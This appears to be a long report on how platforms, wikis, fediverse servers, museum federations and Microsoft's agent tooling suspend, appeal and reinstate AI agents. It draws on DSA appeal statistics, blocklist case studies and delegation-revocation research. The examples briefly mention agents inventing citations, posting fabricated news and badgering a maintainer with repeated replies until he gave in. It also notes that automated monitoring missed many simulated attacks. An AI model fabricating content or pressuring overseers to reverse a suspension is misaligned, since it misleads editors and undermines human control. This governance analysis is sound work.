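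Software alone handles most cases. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content from Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. The software also ranks cases for human review by how severe they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule.

When a user appeals a decision, the person who made it may end up judging the case again. Under GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* policy, people decide every appeal, and the employee who made the original decision may reverse it. But if that employee would reject the appeal, a different employee must review it independently. GitHub will also reduce a penalty that was too severe, which a yes-or-no vote on a suspension doesn't allow.

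Outside bodies review very few cases. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review some of its hardest decisions, but the board is now examining for the first time how the company disables accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. A volunteer project may have a spam filter, patrollers and administrators for the earlier stages, but it rarely has anyone outside the project to hear an appeal.

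### The Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the law requires most of these stages. Suppose a platform suspends a developer's account because the developer's agent has been posting illegal advertisements. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the case would go like this:

1. Somebody reports the advertisements. The platform must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and independence.
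2. The platform suspends the account and gives the developer its reasons. They include the facts, the rule, how long the suspension lasts, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision.
3. The developer can complain to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months. Article 20, *Internal complaint-handling system*, covers suspended accounts as well as removed posts, reduced visibility and withheld payments. The platform can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone.
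4. The developer can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform, which must nevertheless engage with it in good faith.

The developer can also go to court. The act exempts small companies from the complaint and settlement stages, but not from giving reasons.

Trusted flaggers can ask for action but can't order it, and a regulator can withdraw the status from one that sends too many inaccurate reports. On Facebook, 79% of their reports led to removals in the first half of 2025, while 19% of ordinary users' reports led to a removal or restriction. But the 79% excludes 339 reports from trusted flaggers that Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action. If all of them concerned Facebook, the rate would fall to 43%. Trusted flaggers' reports get priority,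 but the median response time was only slightly shorter, at 8.4 hours compared with 9.2 for everyone else. A wiki could treat its experienced patrollers similarly, by putting their reports about agents at the top of the list without letting them block anyone.

The act also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports or complaints from anyone who frequently sends clearly unfounded ones. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on the platforms' own data, counts 1.65 million such suspensions over complaints in the second half of 2025, about 92% of them at YouTube, but only 438 over reports. That makes it hard to rely on this rule against a rival who keeps reporting a competitor's agent, although the figures do not show how many unfounded reports there were.

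### How the appeals turned out

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the total for internal complaints since the act took effect. Maynard's figures cover a more recent half-year. The other two rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) and *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which contain the largest available set of published outside reviews.

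| Type of review | Period | Decisions reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, all reporting platforms | First two years of the act | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal, largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside, where the center saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Outside, where the center saw the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Not given | 74% |

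Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. In the year to March, it took an average of 65 days to decide a case, and it has since reported cutting that by two weeks. Even 50 days would be a long suspension for an agent that installs security fixes.

In 72% of its decisions in the year to March, the center found for the user by default because the platform had not sent it the content to review. Counting those cases would raise the users' success rate from 59% to 88%. These defaults probably help explain Maynard's finding that 85.5% of all outside decisions went against the platforms.

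Account suspensions, the closest equivalent to suspending an agent, had the least evidence. The center accepted more than 5,000 disputes about them but could review the content in fewer than 150, and overturned 35% of those. It asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and some say they can't find it. If an administrator links to an agent's harmful edits when blocking it, the appeal will be much easier to review.

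Winning an appeal does not guarantee that the decision will be followed. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues measured how often platforms handled content as User Rights, a German dispute body, had recommended. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok but around 13% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have a stake in platforms taking its decisions seriously.

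The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, likewise found that the system works but depends on clearer law and better cooperation. At the end of that month, Meta accepted binding commitments to make reporting and complaints easier on Facebook and Instagram within four months, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

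### What a reversal rate measures

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the act provides to an error rate that platforms calculate for themselves. It is a poor substitute because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a code-hosting site suspends 1,000 agents, 50 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 5%. The operators of 30 wrongly suspended agents appeal, and so do the operators of 30 correctly suspended ones. If the reviewers judge every case correctly, they reverse 30 of the 60 appealed suspensions, for a reversal rate of 50%.

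Suppose appealing becomes easier, and 270 of the rightly suspended operators appeal instead of 30. The reversal rate drops from 50% to 10%, though the site has made the same mistakes. A reviewer can also bring the rate to zero by rejecting every appeal.

TikTok's figures show how much the measures can differ. It reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it resolved in the second half of 2025, but according to Social Media Today it also found 97.6% of its automated decisions to be correct. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts its removals in that period at about 112 million. At 46.2%, 15.4 million complaints would produce about 7.1 million reversals, or 6.4% of the removals. That comparison is rough because users can also complain about decisions other than removals, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. The 97.6% figure depends on TikTok's own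 checks.

Outside reviews can reveal some of the mistakes that internal ones miss. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats them as evidence about decisions that a platform wrongly upheld. It also warns against judging any one platform by totals for all platforms. Success rates also depend on how appeals are counted. In Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, users won 42% of appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates.

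A project that wants to know its error rate should have somebody recheck a random sample of its suspensions, including those that nobody appealed. If it rechecks 100 and finds five mistakes, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. That estimate is still imprecise, but it does not depend on which operators appealed.

### Undoing a colleague's decision

On Wikipedia, a blocked user can ask for a review on their own talk page. The administrator who imposed the block should not be the one to decline the request. Another administrator can lift the block, but should normally contact the first one beforehand unless the block was an obvious mistake.

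Wikipedia also forbids "wheel warring", in which administrators use their powers to undo and redo one another's actions. Once an administrator has reversed a colleague's action, nobody should repeat the original action until a discussion reaches agreement. Administrators who ignore this rule can lose their position.

The rule ends the fight quickly, but it favors whoever acts second. Suppose Ana blocks an agent for inventing citations and Ben unblocks it an hour later. Each could act alone, but Chloe, who agrees with Ana, must not block the agent again for the same citations until the administrators have talked. That may be a reasonable way to settle doubt about a human editor accused of rudeness, but an agent can make thousands of edits during the discussion.

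As in the earlier example of five holders, if anyone can lift a suspension alone, the most trusting person effectively decides. If ten other administrators review a harmful agent that Ana has blocked, and each independently has a 10% chance of thinking it harmless, the chance that at least one would release it is 65%. If two must agree, the chance of release falls to 26%, and if three must agree, to 7%.

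A project could therefore keep Wikipedia's ban on repeated reversals but require two other administrators to approve the release of an agent that can do serious damage. A less dangerous agent could return with limited permissions if one other administrator approved. Whoever ordered the suspension should still be able to lift it alone after noticing a mistake, unless someone else has since confirmed the suspension.

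Some Wikipedia blocks are already harder to lift than others. To lift a block that enforces an Arbitration Committee decision, for example, an administrator needs either the consent of the administrator who imposed it or clear agreement among other editors.

### How the 737 MAX came back

The two crashes that led regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. In November 2019 Boeing suggested it could resume deliveries the next month. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused to commit to a date and lifted its grounding order a year later.

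By then the FAA had specified what had to change. The new software compared readings from two sensors, acted only once each time the sensors detected a problem, and let the pilots overpower it. Boeing also had to correct a warning display and separate some wiring. Pilots needed new training, and airlines had to test the sensors and fly each grounded aircraft before it could carry passengers. The FAA's own pilots tested the changes, and its inspectors, not Boeing's, approved each newly built aircraft for delivery.

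Two months later, European regulators made a separate decision to let the aircraft return to service with slightly narrower permissions. For the time being, they told crews not to use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

Rules for AI rarely go into this much detail. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully sets out when it may start again. Practice is sometimes better than the rules. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 returned after the company trained a filter to block the bypass that had worried the US government.

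A suspension that expires automatically after 72 hours is suitable when nobody has confirmed that the agent caused harm. Once reviewers have established that an agent invented forty citations, for example, waiting a few more days will not correct the fault, so the operator should have to answer four questions.

| Question | Poor answer | Answer that a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The operator told the agent to be careful | The program rejects any citation whose source it cannot open |
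| Who tested it? | The operator, on a few easy pages | A reviewer, on the forty old cases and 300 new ones |
| What may it do now? | Everything it did before | Suggest ten citations a day for 30 days, which editors check |
| Who is responsible? | Nobody, or the agent itself | A person who answers within a day and can switch the program off |

The old cases show only whether the repair fixes the known fault, so the new ones check whether it works on anything else. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 300 tests without a mistake, that is under 1%. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tests, too many for most volunteers to check.

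Suggestions that the agent makes under the narrower permissions can serve as some of the tests. Ten a day for 30 days would add another 300 tests, on real pages instead of examples that the agent might recognize as a test. At one minute each, editors would need five hours to check them. The operator could pay for some of that work or recruit volunteers, provided that somebody independent rechecks a sample.

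Restoring an agent is harder in one respect than returning the 737 MAX to service, because an operator can replace the model behind an agent in a minute, and the provider may update it without asking. The decision to restore the agent should therefore specify the model version that the reviewers tested. If the operator later switches models, the agent could go back to only making suggestions until it passes again.

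Reviewers should ask these questions only after deciding that the suspension was justified, because an innocent operator may be unable to prove that a nonexistent problem has gone away. If the suspension was a mistake, the agent should get all its permissions back immediately.

### When nobody knows the operator

Under the Digital Services Act, only people and organizations can be users of a service, so an agent has no right of its own to complain. The platform must give reasons for a suspension only to users whose contact details it knows. An anonymous operator may therefore learn of the suspension only when the agent stops working.

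An appeal against a mistaken suspension does not need to come from the operator. If a stranger points out that the forty "invented" citations come from a real but obscure journal, a reviewer can look up the journal without knowing who the stranger is. The maintainer of a small project that relied on the agent should also be able to appeal, since the suspension affects that project too.

When an agent has done real damage, a request to return rests on a promise that somebody will watch it and stop it if necessary. The operator doesn't have to publish a legal name. A pseudonym with several years of good work may be enough, since its owner has a reputation to lose. The operator of a new, unknown account has no such reputation, so they might have to identify themselves privately to a reviewer or find an established contributor willing to share responsibility.

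Proving control of the agent's account does not establish who the operator is. At Fedora, a thief with Giovannini's passwords could have passed that test as easily as Giovannini. Outside bodies may not help either. Appeals Centre Europe does not handle hacked accounts, and Hungary's dispute body has turned away users whose accounts were suspended after being hacked, according to Eder and colleagues.

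The agent may also write its own appeal, as TomWikiAssist in effect did with its complaints. Reviewers could treat the appeal as they would a stranger's, accepting whatever they can check without trusting the source. A link to the obscure journal is useful evidence whoever sends it. Reviewers can't rely on an apology, an account of the agent's good intentions or a promise to do better, because the operator can later change the agent's instructions and an agent's explanation of why it did something may be wrong.

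The reviewers should still be willing to read what an agent writes. If the operator has disappeared, the agent may have the only record of which pages it changed and where its text came from. The reviewers should ask for the original logs, because a summary the agent writes afterwards may leave out the important part.

Appeals also need a length limit. An agent can easily produce a hundred pages of argument, and the Anaconda maintainer at Fedora eventually gave in to one that kept replying. A project could allow one appeal of 500 words, plus links, and accept another only if it contains new evidence.

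Charging a fee is another way to discourage weak appeals. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which users paid a substantial fee for outside review and got it back if they won. The review made platforms' decisions more accurate. The European law allows only a small fee, and all eleven certified bodies now charge users nothing, because users would otherwise choose a free competitor. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards the number of cases over their quality. They work with an industry group whose members pay for the cases, but the concern is stronger when software can write the complaints.

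A volunteer project would probably do better to require effort than to charge a fee. A $20 fee would not trouble a company running a thousand agents but might put off a student running one, while answering the four questions properly takes both of them some work.

### Should the person who suspended the agent decide?

Someone who has publicly suspended an agent has a motive to believe the decision was right. A second person can review the evidence without having to admit a mistake. Having that person decide the appeal also protects whoever ordered the suspension, since an angry operator gains nothing by pestering someone who can't restore the agent. The operator may pressure the reviewer instead, which is another reason to announce decisions in a team's name.

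On the other hand, the person who ordered the suspension usually knows the case best. Another reviewer has to read the edits from the beginning and may miss something. In a project with three volunteers, whoever ordered the suspension may also be the only one who understands the damaged code.

The delay is fairly small while everybody is available. Assume each of the three takes 24 hours on average to answer, with the same pattern of response times as in the earlier examples. If any of them can decide the appeal, the first answers after eight hours on average. Excluding whoever ordered the suspension raises the average to 12 hours, and requiring both of the others to agree raises it to 36. But if one of those two runs the agent, only one suitable reviewer is left, and the average wait is 24 hours. If that reviewer is then away for two weeks, nobody can hear the appeal during that time.

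GitHub's rule would save much of the work, because a colleague has to step in only when the volunteer who suspended the agent would reject the appeal. At User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions early in 35.8% of completed cases, ranging from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. A small project should still require a second person to agree before reinstating an agent that can install software, because one tired volunteer may give in to a persistent operator.

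Three friends may not be very independent of one another. Two small projects could agree to hear each other's difficult appeals. The visiting reviewer would decide only whether the linked edits support the suspension, so they wouldn't need to know the code or hold any passwords. If nobody is available, the volunteer who suspended the agent could decide alone, publish the reasons and let the operator ask again when a colleague returns.

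## Who can suspend an agent that works across a federation?

In a federation, each server's administrators decide whom to admit, and they cannot overrule one another. An operator who wins an appeal on one server may therefore find the agent still blocked on forty others.

Mastodon belongs to the "fediverse", thousands of social media servers that exchange posts through the ActivityPub protocol. Every account has a home server but can follow and reply to accounts on other servers. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) explains that only the home server's administrator can remove an account's posts or send it a warning. Administrators of other servers can try persuasion, put up with the problem, or filter or block what arrives.

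The administrator of an agent's home server comes closest to being able to stop the agent everywhere, because closing its account ends everything it does through that account. But the agent's operator can open an account on another server or start a new server. An interviewee in Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists* estimated that starting a server takes about 20 minutes and a cheap domain name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that organizations lose "unilateral reach" when they deploy agents into a shared environment, even under agreed rules. Fediverse servers have less in common, since they share a protocol but have no agreed rules.

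### Limiting, blocking and cutting off

Suppose an agent with an account on a server called Birch keeps replying to strangers with links to invented news stories. The administrators of a second server, Cedar, can respond with any of the measures in the table. The last three follow the definitions in *Blocklists*, a guide from the Mastodon server Hachyderm.

| Measure on Cedar | What it does | Who else it affects |
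|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's account | Hides its posts from people who don't follow it | Almost nobody |
| Block the agent's account | Stops its posts from reaching Cedar | Its followers on Cedar |
| Reject media from Birch | Keeps out pictures and video | Everyone on Birch who posts them |
| Limit Birch | Removes its posts from Cedar's public feed, but people can still follow its accounts | Everyone on Birch who wants new readers |
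| Suspend Birch | Ends all contact between the two servers | Everyone on Birch, and their friends on Cedar |

Suspending a whole server is hard to undo. On Mastodon, it deletes the record of who follows whom between the two servers, and Colglazier and colleagues note that users don't usually get a direct notice. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023) quotes Mastodon's technology chief, Renaud Chaput, on plans to show people their lost connections and add a button to restore them. Without such a button, people must rebuild those connections by hand after the administrators lift the suspension.

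Blocking the account is therefore the better first step, unless the agent is the only user of its server. Cedar's administrators can then report it to Birch. For *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people with experience of Mastodon moderation. One of them blocks a server when its moderators ignore a problem or cause it themselves, which is a sensible test for agents too. If Birch closes the account within a day, Cedar has no reason to cut off Birch's other users. If Birch lets anybody register and five more agents arrive from it the next week, Cedar will not keep up by blocking them one at a time.

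### Users of a blocked server

Two studies have measured how server blocks affect users on the blocked servers. In *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,298 servers running Pleroma, another fediverse program. They found that 86.2% of users had accounts on a server that at least one other server rejected. Of the rejected servers, 86.8% had fewer than ten rejections, so most had lost contact with only a few others.

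Hassan and colleagues then used Google's Perspective software to score posts by about 1,620 users of rejected servers. Perspective rates text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as toxicity. They counted a user as harmful if the user's posts averaged at least 0.8 for toxicity, profanity or sexually explicit content. By that standard, 95.8% of the users were harmless.

The figure probably makes the blocks look more unfair than they were. Someone who sends one threat among ten friendly messages would have a low average and count as harmless. Even on Kiwi Farms, a server well known for trolling, the average toxicity score was only 0.24. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 reduces the harmless share to 86.4%, but that figure still relies on averages. The study is better evidence that server blocks affect many people who have done nothing wrong than it is of their exact number.

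Colglazier and colleagues measured how 214 blocks between servers affected people who had previously exchanged replies across the severed connection, comparing them with similar users whose servers were not involved. On the blocked servers, the median number of posts per person fell from 18.5 in the week before the block to 13 in the week after, while the comparison group's median stayed at 20.5. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the blocks reduced posting by about 21%. They found no clear change in activity on the servers that did the blocking, or in the toxicity of posts on either side.

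An administrator who blocks a server therefore loses little and puts most of the burden on others, like the residents in Buchanan and Tullock's example who order street repairs at their neighbors' expense. People on the blocked server also can't easily leave. According to *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024), Mastodon's own documentation contradicts the common claim that users can take their posts with them to another server.

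A person who loses half their audience may lose interest in posting, but an agent told to post every hour will probably continue. If so, cutting off Birch would discourage the people there more than the agent.

The study could include only blocks that servers made public. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users and found that only 364 (20.1%) published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Unpublished blocks may have different effects, and the people they affect have less chance of contesting them.

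### Shared blocklists

Many administrators import a blocklist of servers that somebody else has compiled. This falls between acting alone and acting together, because each server chooses whether to use the list, but the compiler's decisions then take effect on many servers at once. A new server that imports the list is protected from known troublemakers before they cause trouble there, but it also inherits the compiler's mistakes.

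*My Fediverse blocklists* (Seirdy, 2023) explains how the moderator Seirdy compiles a list called Tier-0. A server normally qualifies if it appears on the blocklist of Seirdy's own server and on at least 15 of the blocklists of 27 other servers that Seirdy has chosen. Seirdy can add a very dangerous server immediately and has vetoed a few controversial ones that met this threshold. Seirdy keeps the 27 sources secret so that people will blame Seirdy, not the sources, for any errors.

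The veto is meant to break a feedback loop. If Seirdy listed every server that enough others had blocked, subscribers who imported the list would block those servers too, and their blocks would count as further evidence against the servers. Copying also weakens the threshold, because if 12 of the 27 sources automatically imported the same outside list, one mistake on that list would supply 12 of the 15 votes needed. Seirdy therefore sometimes raises the threshold when a new source mostly copies other lists.

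An error in April 2023 shows how much the listing rule matters. Seirdy was helping another compiler, Oliphant, whose "unified max" list included every server that any trusted source had blocked. One source was a server with a single user, who had blocked other servers for personal reasons, including discomfort with discussions of sex and romance. The user had warned both compilers, but they used the blocks anyway, with Seirdy's encouragement. A member of one of the listed servers objected that the list could harm queer communities that discuss sex openly.

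Tier-0 used the same source but did not import the personal blocks, because each entry required agreement from other servers and from Seirdy's own. On Oliphant's list, any one source could add a server for every subscriber. Oliphant removed the source and stopped producing the list. The list had never been meant for direct use, but Seirdy concluded that saying so was not enough, since administrators might import it without reading the instructions. Seirdy's own lists contain fake entries that the instructions tell readers to delete, so if these entries turn up on a large server's blocklist, its moderators probably never read the instructions.

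IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, compiles a list called CARIAD from the blocks of large, established servers. Its staff review new entries. Administrators can limit the list to servers that at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the sources block. IFTAS warns that the list reflects the prejudices of white people and the global north, and that large providers are more willing to block a small server than a big one. A server with a million users may therefore stay off the list longer than one with fifty, even if the agents on both behave identically.

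To get off CARIAD, someone at the listed server must email IFTAS evidence that the problem has been resolved. IFTAS usually handles requests within three business days and charges nothing. The rule suits a server that has removed a harmful agent, but a server listed by mistake has nothing to resolve and would need a separate way to show that the original evidence was wrong.

A correction also has to reach the subscribers. An earlier version of the policy said that IFTAS's subscription tool, FediCheck, would remove a delisted server's block from every subscribing server, but an administrator who had downloaded the list only once would have kept the block. Automatic updates can also stop working. IFTAS's *Deprecation notice CARIAD Domain Observatory transition* (2026) announced in July that the web service behind the list was broken and told administrators to move to new files. Any server still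 relying on the old service could miss later corrections.

### The day everyone was a spammer

Email has used shared blocklists for much longer. SpamCop, owned by Cisco, lists IP addresses that have sent spam. A mail server checks a sender by looking up a name made from the sender's IP address and SpamCop's domain. If the lookup succeeds, the sender is on the list.

On January 31, 2021, SpamCop's domain registration expired. According to LinuxSecurity's *Countless emails wrongly blocked as spam*, a company that parks unused domains then answered every lookup, which made every sender look like a known spammer. Mail servers around the world rejected legitimate messages. Products from the security company Sophos included SpamCop in their default settings, so Sophos told affected customers in its *Advisory* (2021) to remove it temporarily.

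No voting threshold could have prevented this, because nobody had decided to list anyone. The subscribers needed their own check. The monitoring service HetrixTools (2021) noticed an unusual rise in listings, stopped using SpamCop the same day and resumed the next day, after the domain had been renewed. A fediverse server could automate noticing the rise and suspending the list. If a list that normally blocks 2% of incoming accounts suddenly blocks 90%, the software should ignore the update until a person has looked at it.

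Operators of email blocklists can also add wrong entries deliberately. The Nexus of Privacy cites a 2012 guide to running these lists that describes "spite listings" of people who had insulted an operator. A shared list of harmful agents would give its compiler similar power over competitors. Publishing the evidence for each entry would help. So would letting administrators import new entries as limits and turn them into suspensions after checking them.

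### When two organizations authorize the same agent

Agents can also work across organizations that have agreed to cooperate. Suppose a group of museums shares an image library, and the library lets each museum appoint agents to write captions. Museums A and B both appoint agent C, which passes some of the work to a translation agent, D. The delegations run like this:

Library → A and B; A → C; B → C; C → D

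If museum A withdraws its permission, the library has to decide whether C must stop. *VERA*, which lets an agent continue if it has valid permission by another route, looks for an unbroken chain of delegations from a trusted starting point, here the library. When someone withdraws a set of delegations R from the graph G, the agents that must stop are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

Here reach(G) means everyone a chain from the library reaches, and the backslash means "except". Before any withdrawal, the chains reach A, B, C and D. If A withdraws its permission from C, the chains still reach all four because C still has permission from B, so nobody stops. If B also withdraws its permission from C, the chains reach only A and B, so C and D stop.

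Many systems would instead stop everything below the withdrawn delegation in the chain. When A withdrew, they would stop C and D even though B still wanted their work. A system that searched only A's own records could make the opposite mistake. If B had never appointed C, and D belonged to a third museum, it would stop C but leave D running.

If A and B withdraw at the same moment, software that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will find another valid chain both times and stop no agents. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated sets of simultaneous withdrawals, this method missed at least one agent that should have been stopped.

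*VERA*'s main test ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had permission from more than one source. *VERA* then simulated withdrawing individual delegations. In 320 cases where a shared agent still had another source of permission, *VERA*'s rule always kept it running, while stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation always suspended it. Searching only one organization's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have taken effect across an organizational boundary.

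The first of those results follows from the definitions of the two rules, so it shows that the software applied its rule correctly, but not that the agents should have kept running. The repeated runs were also identical by design, so the 320 cases probably represent only 16 different situations. It is more useful for a federation that each organization can check signed records of the delegations itself, without asking a central office. The checker rejected all 760 attempts to use an unauthorized signature or hide a delegation. *VERA* leaves the delivery of withdrawal notices to other systems.

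### One withdrawal or all of them?

*VERA* requires every organization that authorized an agent to withdraw its authorization before the agent stops. This risks late suspension, since a harmful agent can continue as long as one organization trusts it. Letting any one withdrawal stop the agent everywhere risks wrongful suspension instead, since a single mistaken or hostile organization can stop an agent that all the others want.

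Both problems grow with the number of organizations. Suppose ten museums have authorized an agent. Each judges independently and, as in the earlier example of five holders, withdraws authorization from 5% of good agents and 80% of bad ones. If one withdrawal is enough to stop an agent, the museums stop 40% of good agents and practically all bad ones. If all ten must withdraw, they stop almost no good agents but only 11% of bad ones.

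Each rule can also be abused. If one withdrawal is enough to suspend an agent, a museum could authorize a rival's agent just to gain the power to stop it. An operator needs only one friendly museum to keep a harmful agent running if all must withdraw. The library can reduce both risks by carefully choosing which museums may appoint agents.

The better rule depends on why the organization is withdrawing. If museum A has run out of money for captions, B has no reason to lose the agent. If A has found that C invents the names of previous owners, B probably has the same problem and doesn't know it. Under *VERA*, the result is the same in both cases, although the paper notes that people may want to revoke everything an agent holds for other reasons, such as a stolen key.

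The library could therefore ask museums to say whether they are ending an arrangement or reporting harm. *VERA*'s rule would apply to ending an arrangement. A report of harm would pause C throughout the library for up to 24 hours while B read the evidence. B could end the pause early by confirming that it still wanted C and accepting responsibility for its work. If B didn't reply, the pause could lapse for an agent that only suggests captions but continue for one that can delete images. Whatever B decided, A could still keep C off its own systems.

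### What administrators owe other servers

People often join or run a small server because they want to set their own rules, so a duty to copy other servers' suspensions would defeat that purpose. A duty to warn other servers is much less demanding, because whoever receives the warning still decides what to do. Adam Williamson's warnings to other projects after the Fedora incident worked this way.

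Warnings can also reveal patterns that no single administrator could see. *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* describes accounts that appeared independent and were spread over many Mastodon servers. Their identical usernames and posting schedules were easier to spot on Bluesky, another social network, where copies of their posts appeared together. IFTAS published the usernames. It also considered recommending limits on the abandoned servers that hosted some of the accounts, but did not immediately do so.

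There are good reasons not to require a warning after every block. One moderator told Zhang and colleagues that right-wing users report queer people in large numbers to get them banned, and feared the same could happen to servers. Seirdy keeps the evidence for one large blocklist private because publishing it could lead to harassment. Volunteers also have limited time. A reasonable duty to warn would cover agents that have done real harm and seem likely to do it elsewhere, and would start with the home server.

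IFTAS's *Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (SW-ISAC)* describes its invitation-only group for sharing information about threats. IFTAS also posts public advisories. In one, it reported that networks of bots were overrunning a server whose administrators had not answered reports, direct messages or emails. It said it was reviewing the server for its list of abandoned servers and asked anyone who knew the administrators to contact them. The advisory gave other servers time to protect themselves without prejudging the review.

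Zhang and colleagues recommend that records of a block include who acted, when and why. A warning about an agent should contain a little more:

- **Identity:** the exact account and home server, and the operator if known
- **Conduct:** what the agent did and when, with links to archived copies
- **Source:** whether the sender saw the harm or is repeating another server's warning
- **Response:** what the sender has limited or blocked, and when that ends
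- **Contact:** whether the home server and operator have replied, and what they said
- **Doubts:** what the sender doesn't know, including whether the account might belong to a person
- **Corrections:** whom to tell about a mistake, and where the sender will post a retraction

The source of a warning matters because twenty servers may repeat the same one, and an administrator who counts them as twenty independent reports will be far too confident. It can also be unclear who is behind an account. In August 2023, Seirdy withdrew a description of one account as a bot after the administrator of its server said it belonged to a real person. Anyone who sends a similar warning about an agent should send any correction to everyone who received the original, and servers that blocked the account automatically should be able to unblock it automatically.

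## Who should be able to suspend an agent on a shared platform?

Servers in a federation are equals, but a shared platform has layers, and each layer can cut off whoever depends on it. Suppose a charity runs an agent on an office platform to answer its email, and the agent relies on another company's model. Five parties could suspend the agent.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop | Who else may suffer |
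|---|---|---|---|
| User | The task and its results | The agent's work for that user | Usually nobody |
| Tenant's administrator | The agent's activity in the charity's account | One of the charity's agents, or all of them | Colleagues who rely on them |
| Host | Patterns across many tenants | An agent or a tenant's whole account | Everyone at the charity |
| Model provider | What goes into and comes out of the model | A customer's access, or the model itself | Everyone who shares the account or model |
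| Government | What companies and its own experts report | Whatever the law lets it order a company to stop | Possibly every customer |

One company can occupy two layers, as Anthropic does by providing the Claude models and hosting services for using them. These layers describe who decides on a halt, unlike Perez's six sites, which describe where it takes effect.

The lower layers of a shared platform usually know more than the host about what an agent is for. For example, a charity's administrator knows that 5,000 emails in an hour are the annual appeal for donations. The host may mistake them for spam, but it can also see when agents at forty other tenants start sending the same suspicious message.

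Model providers miss problems too. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time.

The agent can run only if all five layers allow it, so any layer can suspend it alone, even if a committee decides for that layer. Each added layer makes wrongful suspensions more likely, as they were when any of five holders could act.

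### Who can suspend an agent at Microsoft

Microsoft's documentation shows how a large host divides the power to suspend agents. An organization using Microsoft's services has its own tenant, and its agents can have identities in Entra, Microsoft's login system. Agents with similar jobs can share a "blueprint", a template for creating their identities.

| Who acts | What they can suspend | Main limit |
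|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, who makes decisions about whether an agent is still needed | An agent they sponsor | Can't restore it |
| Agent administrator | One agent or a blueprint | A shared blueprint may affect other organizations |
| Administrator of access policies | All the organization's agent identities | Harmless agents stop too |

The limit on sponsors is an example of separate rules for suspension and restoration. A sponsor acting alone can disable an agent, but according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, an owner or administrator has to turn it back on. The rule was not always clear, since Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) lists "enabling" among a sponsor's powers and then excludes it in the next paragraph.

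A disabled agent can't get new access tokens, but its old ones normally last 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Some Microsoft services can cut off access almost immediately through a feature called continuous access evaluation. But Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* explains that a program can opt out by omitting a declaration from its request. An administrator should test how quickly an agent stops before relying on this feature.

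Administrators can also block an agent for everyone in the organization through a separate control panel. Which apps the block affects depends on the tool used to build the agent. Microsoft says blocking an agent made with its Copilot Studio tool also affects Outlook and Teams, while blocking one made with SharePoint or Foundry affects only Copilot Chat. Deleting certain agents is irreversible and can take up to 24 hours to reach every user, though they can't use the agent in the meantime.

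Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a temporary emergency hold on all of an organization's agents. It recommends first running the hold in a mode that only reports what it would block. That test would waste time during an attack, so an organization should run it beforehand.

Microsoft warns that a broad hold can make some features fail without explanation. It also warns that blocking agent identities may lead staff to build agents under ordinary application accounts, where they are harder to recognize. Some older agents already have such accounts, so a hold on agent identities would not affect them.

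A suspension can also affect other organizations. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records a warning that disabling a shared blueprint everywhere can make agents in other tenants fail. If the charity's email agent came from a software company's blueprint, the company could stop the agent by disabling that blueprint to deal with a fault at another customer.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

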